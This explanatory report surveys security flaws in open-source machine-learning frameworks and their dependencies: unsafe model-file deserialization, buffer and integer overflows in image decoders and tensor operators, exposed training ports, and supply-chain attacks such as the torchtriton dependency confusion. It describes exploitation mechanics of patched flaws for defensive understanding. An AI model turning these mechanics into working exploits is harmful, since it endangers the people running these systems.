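# Security vulnerabilities in open-source machine-learning frameworks

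## How a machine-learning application is built and where an attacker can reach it

A machine-learning framework is a software package that provides the components for defining, training and running models. Most machine-learning applications run on one of a handful of frameworks, and the best known are open source, meaning anyone may read, copy and change their code. Developers who use a framework do not have to write their own code for matrix multiplication, image parsing or graphics processors (GPUs), but their applications inherit the errors in the framework's code. Many of these errors are common in large programs of any kind. An attacker who exploits one may not need to know anything about the model, and may gain control of the whole machine.

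Four machine-learning frameworks recur in the literature on security flaws, and their maintenance differs widely. TensorFlow, which Google released in 2015, trains and runs neural networks in research and commercial products. Its active development has largely ended. In March, Kuppala and Witcher (2026) announced in *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* that work would go exclusively to security and bug fixes, updates of dependencies (the separate packages a framework needs to run), and critical fixes from outside contributors. They recommended other frameworks, including PyTorch, for new work in generative AI.

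PyTorch, in which developers define models as ordinary Python code, is changing fast. Version 2.15, released on 28 October 2026, contains 3,117 code changes from 583 contributors, by the project's own count (PyTorch, 2026). The next version is due before the end of the year, according to *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026).

Keras is a high-level Python interface for building neural networks. It relies on another framework to do the arithmetic. Since version 3 it has worked with several such frameworks, and its developers publish its releases separately, as TensorFlow (2025) noted. They maintain it actively, and even the older 3.12 line received stricter checks on model files in 2026, according to NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.12.2*.

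Caffe, a C++ framework that Yangqing Jia began as a doctoral student at Berkeley, is effectively abandoned. The last version on its *Releases* page is 1.0, from April 2017, and the developers described that release as "a shift into maintenance mode". The Linux distribution Debian dropped Caffe from its testing branch in December 2021, according to Debian's *News for package caffe*. Anyone who still runs Caffe will probably have to fix newly found flaws themselves.

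### From an image file to a label

One example of a machine-learning application is a web service that names the main object in a photograph. A user uploads a JPEG file, which reaches the server as a string of bytes. A header near the start gives the picture's width, height and compression details. A decoder, usually a library in C or C++, reads these values, reserves a block of memory for the pixels and unpacks the compressed data into it. The application then resizes the picture to the dimensions its model expects, often 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The result is a tensor, an array of numbers that can have any number of dimensions. This one has three and holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

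The framework passes the tensor through a series of operators, each a numerical routine. A convolution, for example, slides a small grid of learned numbers across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Other operators set negative values to zero, shrink the array or multiply it by a matrix. The last operator produces a score for each category the model can recognise, and the application returns the name of the highest-scoring category. The learned numbers come from a model file, also called a checkpoint, which the server read when it started. Some model files also contain code or the model's structure.

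All this may take the developer only a dozen lines of Python. Most of those lines call compiled C++ or GPU code, because Python is far too slow for the billions of multiplications involved. But the compiled code is less safe. If a Python program tries to access item 150,600 of a list with 150,528 items, it stops with an error. A C++ routine that does the same will read or overwrite whatever is at that place in memory, unless its programmer wrote a check.

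*On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much code lay on each side of this division in January 2023. Its figures include OpenCV, an image-processing library that Caffe and many other programs rely on.

| Software | Lines of C and C++ | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,263,966 | 687,408 |
| OpenCV | 1,372,158 | 35,501 |
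| PyTorch | 1,207,216 | 780,704 |
| Caffe | 61,299 | 5,379 |
| Keras | 0 | 194,240 |

The proportion of each language changes over time and depends on how the code is counted. Debian counts about 1.28 million lines of Python and 0.9 million of C++ in PyTorch 2.6. Unlike the other frameworks, Keras has no C++ of its own, so it exposes users to memory errors only through the packages it runs on. Its own recent flaws are mostly in how it loads files.

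*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017), an early study of flaws in machine-learning software, divides applications into three layers. The top layer holds the application's own logic, the model and the data that training produced. The middle layer is the framework. The bottom layer contains supporting libraries, such as image and audio decoders, the array package NumPy, and protobuf, a format for storing structured data. Frameworks differ in how much they leave to these libraries. TensorFlow had its own image and video code on top of outside packages, while Caffe passed image files straight to OpenCV and similar libraries. Developers mostly see only the top layer, but the bottom layer processes an uploaded photograph first, so an attacker can exploit a flaw in the decoder before the model runs.

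### Kinds of flaw, and the catalogues that record them

A memory-safety flaw is an error that lets a program read or write memory outside the region reserved for it, or memory that the program has already released. TensorFlow's *Releases* page lists a case from 2022 in which the Scatter_nd operator, in the version of TensorFlow for phones and small devices, could write beyond the bounds of its array. The consequences of such a flaw depend on what the affected memory contains. A stray read can disclose another user's data, while a stray write can crash the program or alter a result. If the write changes an address that the processor uses to find its next instruction, the attacker may be able to make the processor run their own instructions.

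That last outcome is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run commands of one's choice on the victim's machine. Security researchers call it remote when the attacker does this over a network. TensorFlow's security policy gives the example of an attacker who uploads a malicious video file to exploit a flaw in the code that handles videos.

An attacker can run arbitrary code without exploiting a memory error. Deserialization means rebuilding program objects from the bytes of a file or network message, and some formats allow those bytes to include code or name functions for the loader to call. Whoever writes such a file can choose what the loading program does. The standard example is Pickle, Python's built-in format. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, treats it as one instance of a common weakness in systems that package data together with code. In Keras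 3.14.0, for instance, a model's description could carry Python code in a Lambda layer, a component that holds a custom function, as OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) describes.

Denial of service means making a program crash, hang or run out of resources so that others cannot use it. TensorFlow's SobolSample operator once lacked a check on its arguments, so an unsuitable value could trigger an internal safeguard that shuts the program down. This is a nuisance on a researcher's laptop, but on a server used by thousands of people, one such request interrupts the service for all of them.

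Specialists track such flaws with three reference systems. A CVE is a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities; the Keras flaw above is CVE-2026-12481. CWE is a standard list of types of software weakness, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) entry lists the flaw under CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data. A CVSS score rates severity from 0 to 10, and the Keras flaw scores 8.8. Lai and colleagues explain that the United States' National Vulnerability Database adds such scores and patch information to CVE entries.

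A CVSS score is calculated by a fixed formula from a few ratings, which assessors assign by judgement. The ratings cover, among other things, whether an attacker can attack over a network, whether a victim must do something first, and how badly the attack would harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3634* (2026) describes a second unsafe deserialization flaw in Keras, in version 3.15.0, which scores 7.8. Its ratings match those of the first flaw except that the assessor classed the attack as local rather than over a network. Both attacks are rated as requiring some action by the victim, such as loading a hostile file, so the gap of a full point probably overstates the difference in danger.

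### The four entry points

An attacker can exploit a flaw only by getting data to the code that contains it. Xiao and colleagues described three routes: the input, the training data and the model. Servers and computing clusters add a fourth, the network interface.

Whoever sends requests controls the input data, so an application is exposed whenever it accepts files or messages from untrusted people, as the photograph service does. A program that reads pictures from a camera wired to the same device is much safer, because an outsider can choose what stands in front of the lens but not the bytes the program receives. Xiao and colleagues cautioned that this protection is incomplete, because someone may tamper with the sensor or, if the camera sends its pictures to a server, work out the protocol and send the server their own bytes.

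The sender of a file has less control over the data as they move through the program. The sender chooses every byte of a JPEG file, including the width and height in its header, but after resizing, the tensor always has the same shape and only its values vary. The decoders are therefore the most exposed part of the program, and an application that accepts ready-made tensors from its users loses the protection that resizing offers. TensorFlow's developers consider it safe to process untrusted files in a few formats, among them PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV and CSV, because of the security history of the libraries that handle them. For all other formats they recommend a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a program cannot reach the rest of the machine. JPEG is not on their list, so under this advice even an ordinary photograph service needs a sandbox.

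Whoever supplies the training data controls their contents. The supplier may be the owner of a website from which a developer collected images, a company that sells labelled data, or a user whose uploads are later used to retrain the model. This exposes the application only during data preparation and training, and only if some of the data come from outside. These stages use the same decoders as the server, so an attacker can use a malformed image in a downloaded collection to attack the training machine, just as they can use an upload to attack the server. Checking the images first does not guarantee protection. Xiao and colleagues observed that frameworks and ordinary image viewers sometimes parse the same file differently, so a person checking the collection may not see what the model will learn from.

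Whoever produces a model file controls its contents, as does anyone who can replace it in storage or on its way to the user. Developers routinely download models trained by strangers. The danger arises when the model is loaded, often on a developer's own computer and before the application has served any requests. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) lists PyTorch's pickle files, TensorFlow's SavedModel, GGUF and Safetensors as the common formats. All of them are binary, so a person cannot easily check that the contents are harmless, but some are more dangerous than others. Because a model can effectively be a program, PyTorch's developers recommend distributing its learned numbers separately from its Python code. They rate Safetensors as the safest format for the numbers, but also the most limited in what it supports.

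The network interface is open to anyone who can connect to a port, one of the numbered channels on which a program listens for messages. Many applications send requests to an inference server, a program that holds a trained model in memory and answers requests over a network. TorchServe, a server from the PyTorch project, uses five ports. According to TorchServe's *Security Policy*, no further security patches are planned, but existing releases can still be downloaded.

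Training across several machines also opens network ports. To run faster, the built-in communication features of TensorFlow and PyTorch use no authorization or encryption, and they execute any work they receive. Both projects warn that these features are for internal use only, since anyone who can reach them can run code with the privileges of the user who started the program. A misconfigured firewall can expose such a cluster to the internet, and an intruder who has taken over one office computer may be able to reach it from inside the network. An attacker here may not need a malformed image or a programming error, because the developers deliberately left out the authorization check.

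### Attacks on what a model has learned

Much of the research on machine-learning security concerns other kinds of attack, such as adversarial examples and data poisoning. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts false or mislabelled examples into the training data so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. Xiao and colleagues point out that neither attack requires a software vulnerability. The photograph service can label a cat as a toaster even when the decoder, the framework and the application all work as intended.

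Only one of the two kinds of attack depends on what the model has learned. If someone replaced all the learned numbers in the photograph service with random ones, an adversarial photograph would serve no purpose, because the model would no longer give correct answers for the photograph to spoil. A JPEG file that makes the decoder write outside its buffer would still do the same harm. The remedies also differ. A programmer can fix a flaw in a decoder with a few lines of code, and every user who installs the update is safe from that flaw. When a model has learned the wrong thing, its developers have to clean the data, train it again or filter what it receives.

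The categories overlap in places. Adversarial examples arrive through the input data and poisoned examples through the training data, by the same routes as malformed files. An attacker who can overwrite the right piece of memory can also change a label without knowing what the model has learned. The owner of the service may then have trouble finding the cause. Xiao and colleagues noted that even telling deliberate manipulation from insufficient training is hard, since in both cases the only visible sign may be that certain pictures keep getting the wrong label.

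## Flaws in the libraries that frameworks depend on

Anyone who installs a framework also installs packages from many other projects, and an error in any of them can expose applications built on the framework to attack. Research on this problem in machine learning largely began with Xiao and colleagues, from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 and two American universities. They examined TensorFlow 1.2.1, Caffe 1.0 and Torch7, a Lua-based predecessor of PyTorch. They counted each framework's lines of code and dependencies, searched for flaws, and tested some of them on sample applications.

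| Framework | Lines of code | Dependencies | CVEs in those dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 887,000 | 97 Python modules | 2 |
| Caffe | 127,000 | 137 compiled libraries | 13 |
| Torch | 590,000 | 48 Lua modules | 11 |

The dependency counts are not quite comparable. For Caffe, the team used a Linux tool that lists every compiled library a program loads, including those that other libraries need. For TensorFlow and Torch, they counted the modules that the code imports by name. Still, a small framework is clearly not always safe, since Caffe had by far the least code of its own and inherited the most flaws.

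The team found several dozen flaws, and 15 of them received CVE numbers. (The last column adds up to more than 15 because Caffe and Torch shared 11.) Eleven of the 15 were in OpenCV. The other four were in NumPy, wave.py (a Python module that reads WAV files), and the image libraries libjasper and OpenEXR, with one in each. None was in a framework's own code, but this is weak evidence that the frameworks were sound, because the team relied mostly on fuzzing (automatically testing a program with large numbers of unusual inputs), and the usual fuzzing tools work much better on file decoders than on a model's arithmetic.

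Twelve of the 15 flaws led to crashes or other denial of service. In one test, Urban Sound Classification, a popular sample program for TensorFlow, hung when given crafted sound files. The most serious result was a remote shell, a command line on the victim's machine that the researchers could use from elsewhere. They obtained it when cpp_classification, the sample image classifier that came with Caffe, opened a crafted picture. They also argued that an attacker could use a memory error to change the label a classifier returns.

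The attacks targeted sample programs, not services in use, but the OpenCV developers confirmed the flaws and patched many of them. According to Xiao and colleagues, the developers had not confirmed the flaws found by Stevens and colleagues, who had also studied how attackers could use OpenCV against machine-learning programs.

### An endless loop in NumPy

The flaw that made the sound classifier hang was in pad(), a NumPy function that adds values to the ends of an array. In one mode, the new values mirror the existing ones. For example, pad() extends 1, 2, 3 on the right with 2, 1. One pass can therefore add at most two values to each side of this array, one fewer than it holds. If the caller wants more, a loop repeats the process on the lengthened array.

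The loop runs while the number of values still missing is greater than the variable safe_pad, which is the number of values one pass can add. For an empty array, safe_pad is 0 − 1 = −1. The number of missing values never falls below zero, so it is always greater than −1 and the loop never ends.

NumPy's pad() function could loop indefinitely when asked to mirror an empty array, keeping a processor busy. NumPy's developers fixed the flaw by adding a check before the loop that stops pad() with an error if the array is empty. On a server, an endless loop can be more troublesome than a crash, because software that restarts crashed programs may not detect a stuck program that is still running.

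### Two missing checks in OpenCV

The flaw that made the remote shell possible was in OpenCV's reader for BMP images. Many BMP files store each pixel as a number that refers to a palette, a table of up to 256 colours. Each colour takes four bytes, so the programmers reserved 256 × 4 = 1,024 bytes for the table. The reader multiplied the number of colours given in the file's header by four and copied that many bytes from the file.

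This works for a well-formed file, but an attacker can put any number in the header. If the number is 300, the reader copies 300 × 4 = 1,200 bytes into a space of 1,024, and the last 176 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The attacker also chooses those bytes, since they come from the same file. If they replace an address that the program later writes to, the attacker can choose where that write goes. Xiao and colleagues used this flaw to write to arbitrary places in memory and take over the program. OpenCV now rejects a file whose number of palette colours is not between 0 and 256.

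The BMP reader also mishandled the picture's height. BMP files usually store the bottom row first, so the reader begins writing at the last row in memory. To find that row, it multiplied the row length by one less than the height. With an unsuitable height, the result could lie outside the memory reserved for the picture.

OpenCV's developers put the fix in the function that opens image files of every format, so it also protects the other decoders. The patch checks that the width and height are greater than zero and within fixed limits, then multiplies them and checks the total number of pixels.

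The patch does this multiplication with 64-bit numbers because a 32-bit result can be wrong due to integer overflow. An unsigned 32-bit number can only go up to 4,294,967,295, and beyond that it starts again from zero. A picture of 65,536 by 65,537 pixels has 4,295,032,832 pixels, but the 32-bit product would be 65,536, so the enormous picture would pass the check.

### Image decoders in 2026

In 2026, familiar programming mistakes still caused several flaws in Pillow, the most widely used image library for Python. In February its maintainers fixed a flaw that let a crafted Photoshop file make Pillow write data outside the image's memory. The decoder had accepted negative positions for tiles, the rectangular pieces in which it processes a picture. Pillow's *12.1.1 (2026-02-11)* (2026) describes a patch that rejects negative positions. Two months later the maintainers corrected the new check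 because it did not allow for integer overflow, according to Pillow's *12.2.0 (2026-04-01)* (2026).

In July, Pillow's developers fixed an endless loop much like the one in NumPy. EPS, a format for printed graphics, can contain blocks of binary data preceded by their length in bytes. If that length was negative, Pillow moved backwards through the file and read the same passage again and again, according to Pillow's *12.3.0 (2026-07-01)* (2026).

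A much larger security release, version 13.0.0, followed on 16 October. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) cites an estimate by the firm OX Security of about 436 million Pillow downloads a month, and adds that most machine-learning projects use the library. PyTorch can run without Pillow, but torchvision, its companion package for images, requires it. Keras uses Pillow to load image files. TensorFlow has its own decoders, so a service that uses only those never runs Pillow's code.

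Whether an application is exposed also depends on what it does with a picture and what else is on the machine. These are five of the flaws that version 13.0.0 fixed:

| Flaw | What triggers it | What else must be present | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashPix overflow | Opening a file | The optional package olefile | Code execution |
| Lossless JPEG overflow | Making a thumbnail | Version 3 of the decoder libjpeg-turbo | Crash |
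| EPS file name | Opening an EPS picture under a name the attacker chose | The program Ghostscript | Command execution |
| TIFF overflow | Saving a compressed TIFF picture to memory | Data from the attacker's file in the saved picture | Crash |
| Animated PNG | Opening a file | Nothing | Excessive memory use |

If olefile is installed, the FlashPix flaw is the most dangerous one for a service that labels uploaded photographs. Opening one crafted file was enough to run the attacker's command. FlashPix is an old picture format that few services have reason to accept, but Pillow identifies these files by their content rather than their names, so a service that accepts only names ending in .jpg is still exposed.

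The JPEG flaw arose from a mismatch between Pillow and libjpeg-turbo. A JPEG decoder can usually produce a picture at half, a quarter or an eighth of its size, which saves time when a program needs only a thumbnail. Pillow's thumbnail() function requests such a reduction and reserves enough memory for one row of the smaller picture. Version 3 of libjpeg-turbo also accepts lossless JPEG, a rare variety, which it always decodes at full size. If Pillow requests an eighth of a lossless picture that is 4,000 pixels wide, it reserves room for 500 pixels, but the decoder writes 4,000. Pillow had never compared the decoder's output width with the width it had reserved, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Pillow package*.

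Version 2 of libjpeg-turbo rejects lossless files, according to vuln.today's *Python Pillow*, so the error in Pillow became exploitable only when a later version of the library began to accept them. A review of Pillow's own code might easily have missed it. Anthropic found the flaw by having its model Claude examine open-source software, and the security firm Ada Logics checked the result by hand. The photograph service is exposed only if it shrinks uploads with thumbnail() or the related function draft(). Pillow's ordinary resize() does not request a reduced picture from the decoder.

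The EPS flaw depends on the file's name, not the picture. To open an EPS file, Pillow passes its name to Ghostscript, a separate program that turns such files into pixels. Ghostscript can interpret certain names as options, including ones that run commands from a second file. The fix gives Ghostscript the file's full path, so the name is no longer read as an option. A service that chooses its own names for uploaded files was never exposed. Pillow's maintainers rated the flaw moderate for this reason, but its CVE entry lists a severity of 9.2 out of 10.

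Some of the flaws matter less to a classifier than to other image services. Several flaws in Pillow left old contents of the program's memory among the pixels of a decoded picture. A website that returns thumbnails could therefore send an attacker fragments of someone else's data. The photograph service returns only the name of an object, so the leaked bytes stay on the server. It also doesn't need to save pictures as TIFF files, so flaws in saving them matter less to it.

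Denial of service is harder to avoid. The header of a 126-byte animated PNG file can give its dimensions as 22,000 by 22,000 pixels. At four bytes per pixel, Pillow reserved about 1.9 gigabytes of memory for such a file before checking whether the image was too large. A 512-byte file in the XBM image format kept a processor busy for about six minutes.

The Hacker News knew of no attacks that used any of these flaws. vuln.today also lists their EPSS scores, which estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The scores are only 0.3 to 0.5 per cent even for the flaws with a severity of 9.2. However, these figures describe the average user, and a company that accepts pictures from the public and has olefile installed has more reason to worry.

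### Copies inside other packages

Updating the operating system does not always update the libraries an application uses. From version 11.1.0, the prebuilt Pillow packages that most people install included their own copy of OpenJPEG, a decoder for JPEG 2000 images. That copy could write outside its allocated memory when a program opened a crafted file with Pillow's default settings. OpenJPEG's developers had fixed the error in their working code but had not yet released the fix. Pillow would still have used its own faulty copy even if an administrator had installed a patched OpenJPEG on the server.

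The same problem slowed the repair of Brotli, a compression format from Google that many websites use to send pages faster. In October 2026 Google fixed a memory-safety flaw in its decoder, which could write past the end of a buffer when it unpacked crafted data. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python* (2026) explains that many programs include their own copies of the decoder, so the developers of each had to release an update. The security company Imperva showed that the flaw allowed code execution in one build of Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers, but nobody had demonstrated this for the other affected software.

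No machine-learning framework is on the list of affected products, and neither TensorFlow nor PyTorch needs Brotli to run. The flaw affects Python applications through two packages, Brotli and brotlicffi. An application is exposed if it has one of them installed and downloads Brotli-compressed data from a server that an attacker controls. This could happen to the photograph service if users can submit a picture's web address instead of uploading a file, or to a developer who collects training images from the web. The danger to machine learning is therefore much narrower than in Pillow's case, because the application has to fetch the hostile data itself.

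### How many projects have vulnerable dependencies

Several surveys have tried to measure the extent of the problem, but their results depend heavily on what they count. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) drew on 854 machine-learning repositories from GitHub and a database of Python security advisories. Its list of the dependencies with the most severe vulnerabilities includes Pillow, TensorFlow itself and OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections. The most frequent problems in the repositories were denial of service, inadequate input checks and buffer overflows.

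The same list includes the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim. A flaw in Vim can endanger a developer who opens a malicious file, but an image classifier does not run Vim when it labels photographs. A dependency can therefore be on the list without exposing a running application to attack.

*Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) examined containers, which bundle an application with the parts of the operating system it needs. General-purpose packages accounted for most of the known flaws, and machine-learning packages for very few. Operating-system packages had more flaws than Python packages and depended on one another in more complicated ways. The applications used none of the packages that came from Conda, a package manager popular among data scientists. The study called for closer scrutiny of machine-learning packages, since they may have few known flaws only because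 few people have looked for them.

Three years later, *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found instead that machine-learning packages posed the greatest risk among the dependencies of 52 open-source large language models (LLMs). The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because a container includes hundreds of operating-system packages that a project's list of dependencies leaves out, and researchers had by then spent three more years looking for flaws in machine-learning software.

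About three quarters of the LLMs listed at least one dependency version with a known flaw. Denial of service was the most common type, at 32.5 per cent. These figures probably overstate the immediate danger, because a project can list a vulnerable package without calling the faulty function. The study did not test whether anyone could exploit the flaws in practice. Updating a dependency was enough for 79 per cent of the fixes, but only 17.3 per cent of the projects had any pull requests, or proposed code changes, that dealt with vulnerabilities.

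Updating a flawed library can break a project, because the new version may not work with the versions of other packages that the project needs. A developer may therefore keep the old version even after learning of its flaw. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, studied security discussions among developers of AI projects and found that incompatible dependencies were one of the most frequent problems.

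### Malicious replacements

The flaws described so far are accidental. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker puts hostile code into a dependency or causes the victim's computer to install a different package in its place. The attacker does not need a malformed picture, because the application runs the hostile code as part of its normal operation.

PyTorch users suffered such an attack in December 2022. The project's nightly builds, unfinished versions for people who want to test the latest changes, required torchtriton, a package for compiling GPU code. PyTorch's developers kept torchtriton in their own package index and had not registered its name on PyPI, the public index from which most Python packages come. Someone else registered the name there and uploaded a malicious package.

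The weakness was in how pip, Python's standard installer, selects between package indexes. The installation command for the nightly builds made pip search both PyTorch's index and PyPI. Pip gives the indexes it searches equal priority and cannot detect that torchtriton should come from only one of them. It installed the copy from PyPI. An attacker using this technique, known as dependency confusion, needs no access to the victim project's computers or accounts, only the name of a private package that nobody has registered on the public index.

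Anyone who used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December could have received the false package. It contained a program that collected environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, along with the keys for logging in to other machines and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. The program sent this data out disguised as requests for internet addresses. It ran only when a user's code imported the package, so some people who installed it lost nothing. The false package did not affect PyTorch's regular releases. PyTorch's developers renamed their own package pytorch-triton and reserved that name on PyPI, which closed this gap but did not change pip's behaviour.

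In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used package for detecting objects in images. This time pip installed the right package from the right index, but the attackers had tampered with it before its publication. The project built its releases with an automated process on GitHub, and one script in that process inserted the name of a contributor's branch (a separate line of development) into a command. Anyone who proposes a change can name their own branch, so an attacker could choose a name that the computer would execute as part of the command. This flaw, called a template injection, gave the attacker a way into the process that produced the official packages.

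As Nguyen and colleagues recount, the resulting packages installed hidden crypto miners, programs that use the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency for someone else. Developers noticed that the package on PyPI differed from the source code on GitHub, so reading the public source code alone would not have revealed the problem. Users of other projects that depend on Ultralytics, including the image-generation program ComfyUI, discovered mining activity on their machines and reported it to those projects. In the main discussion, which grew to more than 150 contributions, developers worked out what had happened and how to remove the miners.

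Crypto miners are comparatively easy to notice because they put a heavy load on the processor, which password theft does not. In October 2026, Trent (2026) reported in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM that stole credentials. LiteLLM is a package that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface, and it usually needs an access key for each company. Removing a malicious package does not make stolen keys safe again, because a thief can keep using them until their owner cancels them.

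## Flaws in the numerical operators

Flaws also occur in the frameworks' own operators. An operator takes one or more tensors and often several parameters, all of which must agree in shape, rank (the number of dimensions), data type and value. The compiled code that does the arithmetic often does not check that they do.

A convolution shows how much there is to check. Besides the picture, it needs the size of the sliding grid (K), the stride (S), which is how far the grid moves at each step, the padding (P), which is the number of extra pixels at each edge, and the dilation (D), which is the spacing between the grid's cells. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, give the formula that links the height of the output to the height of the input:

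H_out = (H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

For a picture 224 pixels high, a grid of size 3, a stride and dilation of 1 and no padding, the output is (224 − 2 − 1) / 1 + 1 = 222 values high. The framework uses this number to reserve memory for the result. A stride of zero makes the formula divide by zero, and a grid much larger than the picture makes the height negative. If the picture is very large, the total number of values may not fit into the variable meant to hold it.

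Each of these mistakes has occurred in a real framework. According to Li and colleagues, GPU code is especially prone to them because developers write much of it by hand and calculate memory addresses directly, which is faster but less safe. The resulting errors often appear only with combinations of parameters that ordinary use and manual tests seldom include.

### Empty and mismatched tensors

TensorFlow's SparseFillEmptyRows operator works on sparse tensors, in which most values are zero. To save space, TensorFlow stores only the nonzero values, in one list, and their positions in another. The operator adds a default value to each row that has no stored values.

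Before TensorFlow runs an operator, it works out the shape of the output, a step known as shape inference. For this operator, the shape inference code did not check whether the input tensors were empty. With an empty tensor, the program could end up using a null pointer, an address that stands for "nothing here", as if it led to data. The C++ standard does not define what happens next, so the program may crash or continue with corrupted data. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-37676* (2021), the developers fixed the flaw in TensorFlow 2.6.0 and in updates to three older versions. (NVD is the National Vulnerability Database.)

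Three months later, the same operator had another entry in the catalogue. The code did not check that the list of positions was as long as the list of values, and if the lengths differed, it accessed memory outside the tensors. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-41224* (2021) lists the possible result as arbitrary code execution. Programmers have to consider each condition separately. A check for empty tensors would not have caught this flaw, since a list of three positions and a list of five values are both non-empty.

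Some operators check their inputs too loosely. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, by Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, gives the example of QuantizeAndDequantizeV2, a TensorFlow operator that rounds values to a coarser scale. Its axis parameter, which selects a dimension of the tensor, may be −1, but the check also accepted lower numbers. Such a number could make the operator read or write memory before the start of the region reserved for it.

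### Numbers that do not fit their variables

Size errors in operators often come from narrowing, in which the program calculates the correct size as a 64-bit number and then copies it into a 32-bit variable, which keeps only the lowest 32 bits. In an image decoder, the error can happen one step earlier, when the program multiplies two 32-bit numbers and the result doesn't fit in 32 bits.

A tensor of 65,536 × 65,537 has 4,295,032,832 elements, the same as the number of pixels in the OpenCV example, so a 32-bit variable storing the count again ends up holding 65,536. At four bytes per element, the tensor needs about 17.2 gigabytes, but a buffer sized from the wrong count has only 262,144 bytes. An operator that tries to store the whole tensor there fills the buffer almost at once and then overwrites the memory after it.

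The result can also be negative. Many 32-bit variables are signed, so half of their range is negative and their largest value is 2,147,483,647. If a program copies 3,000,000,000 into one, the stored value is usually −1,294,967,296. A negative size passes any check that tests only whether the size is below some maximum.

TensorFlow's UnsortedSegmentSum operator could access memory outside its buffers. The operator adds up values by group. For example, given a list of sales and a list of shop numbers, it produces a total for each shop. When the group numbers were 32-bit, the code also narrowed the size of the data and the number of groups to 32 bits, which could make either one negative and cause the out-of-bounds access. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-16778* (2019), TensorFlow's developers found the flaw themselves, fixed it in versions 1.15 and 2.0, and thought it unlikely that anyone could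 exploit it.

Li and colleagues found the same mistake in PyTorch 2.3.1's ConvTranspose2d operator, which performs a transposed convolution and usually enlarges a tensor. With a stride of 200, neighbouring input values end up 200 places apart in the output, so an input with 40,000 rows produces an output with about eight million. PyTorch counted the output elements correctly in 64 bits, then narrowed the count to 32 bits to decide how to divide the work among the GPU's threads. The threads calculated positions in 64 bits, and some wrote outside the tensor's memory. Such writes don't necessarily crash the Python program, so a user may notice only a strange result, or nothing at all.

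An out-of-bounds write may be more dangerous on a GPU than on a CPU. Operating systems normally prevent a program from overwriting its own instructions, but earlier research that Li and colleagues cite found no such protection on GPUs. In principle, an attacker could use an out-of-bounds write to change the code that the GPU is running. Li and colleagues demonstrated the memory errors but not such an attack.

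The usual fix is to use 64-bit variables throughout or to check that a number fits before converting it to a smaller type. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues point out that wider variables take more memory and can slow a program down, so developers have a reason to choose smaller ones. Developers who do so probably expect that no tensor will exceed two billion elements.

### Released memory and null pointers

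TensorFlow's PNG decoder is also an operator. It checked the dimensions of its input, a type of check many operators lack, but one of its flaws was in the code that ran when the check failed. If an image's dimensions were too large, the program freed the decoder's memory and then read the width and height from that memory for an error message, as the code in Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2022-23584 tensorflow* shows. By then, other data might have replaced them. NVD's *CVE-2022-23584* lists the fix in TensorFlow 2.8.0 and in updates to three older versions.

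Another flaw involved TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and small devices. TensorFlow can simplify a model for these devices by merging several operators into one. When testing whether it could merge a certain group, it read the first entry in a list of dimensions without checking that the list wasn't empty. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-37689* (2021), an attacker could craft a model file that made the program follow a null pointer and crash. The three-line patch, which Lai and colleagues reproduce, abandons the merge if the list is empty.

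### Division by zero and failed assertions

Most desktop and server processors interrupt a program that divides an integer by zero, and the operating system then usually ends the program. NVD's *CVE-2021-37675* describes such a flaw in most of TensorFlow's convolution operators. The faulty division was in shape inference, so the program could crash before it processed any image data.

An assertion is a line of code that deliberately ends the whole process if a stated condition does not hold. TensorFlow's developers use assertions, which they write as CHECK, for conditions they believe can never fail. NVD's *CVE-2022-35934* describes an assertion that could fail in the reshape operator, which rearranges a tensor's elements into a new shape. If a caller requested a shape with so many elements that their number overflowed, the assertion shut the program down. CIRCL's *GHSA-f4w6-h4f5-wx45* (2022)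 reproduces the developers' advisory, which calls the flaw "another instance" of one from 2021.

A failed assertion is safer than continuing with a wrong size, because it stops the program before it can overwrite its memory. On a server, an ordinary error would be better, because the application can catch it, refuse that request and continue with the others.

### Operator flaws since 2025

A convolution flaw in TensorFlow 2.18.0 was catalogued as CVE-2025-55559 in September 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-55559* (2025) describes it only as a denial of service that occurs when a Conv2D layer's padding is set to "valid". Taken literally, this would be alarming, because "valid", which means no padding, is the default in Keras.

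Red Hat's *CVE-2025-55559* gives two further conditions. The grid must be too large for the input, and the developer must have compiled the model with XLA, a TensorFlow component that translates a whole model into faster code before running it. With an input 2 pixels high, a grid of size 5 and no padding, the formula for the output height gives (2 − 4 − 1) / 1 + 1 = −2. When XLA computes a negative dimension like this, the process crashes. Without XLA, TensorFlow checks the dimensions as it runs, and the same layer causes no crash, according to Red Hat.

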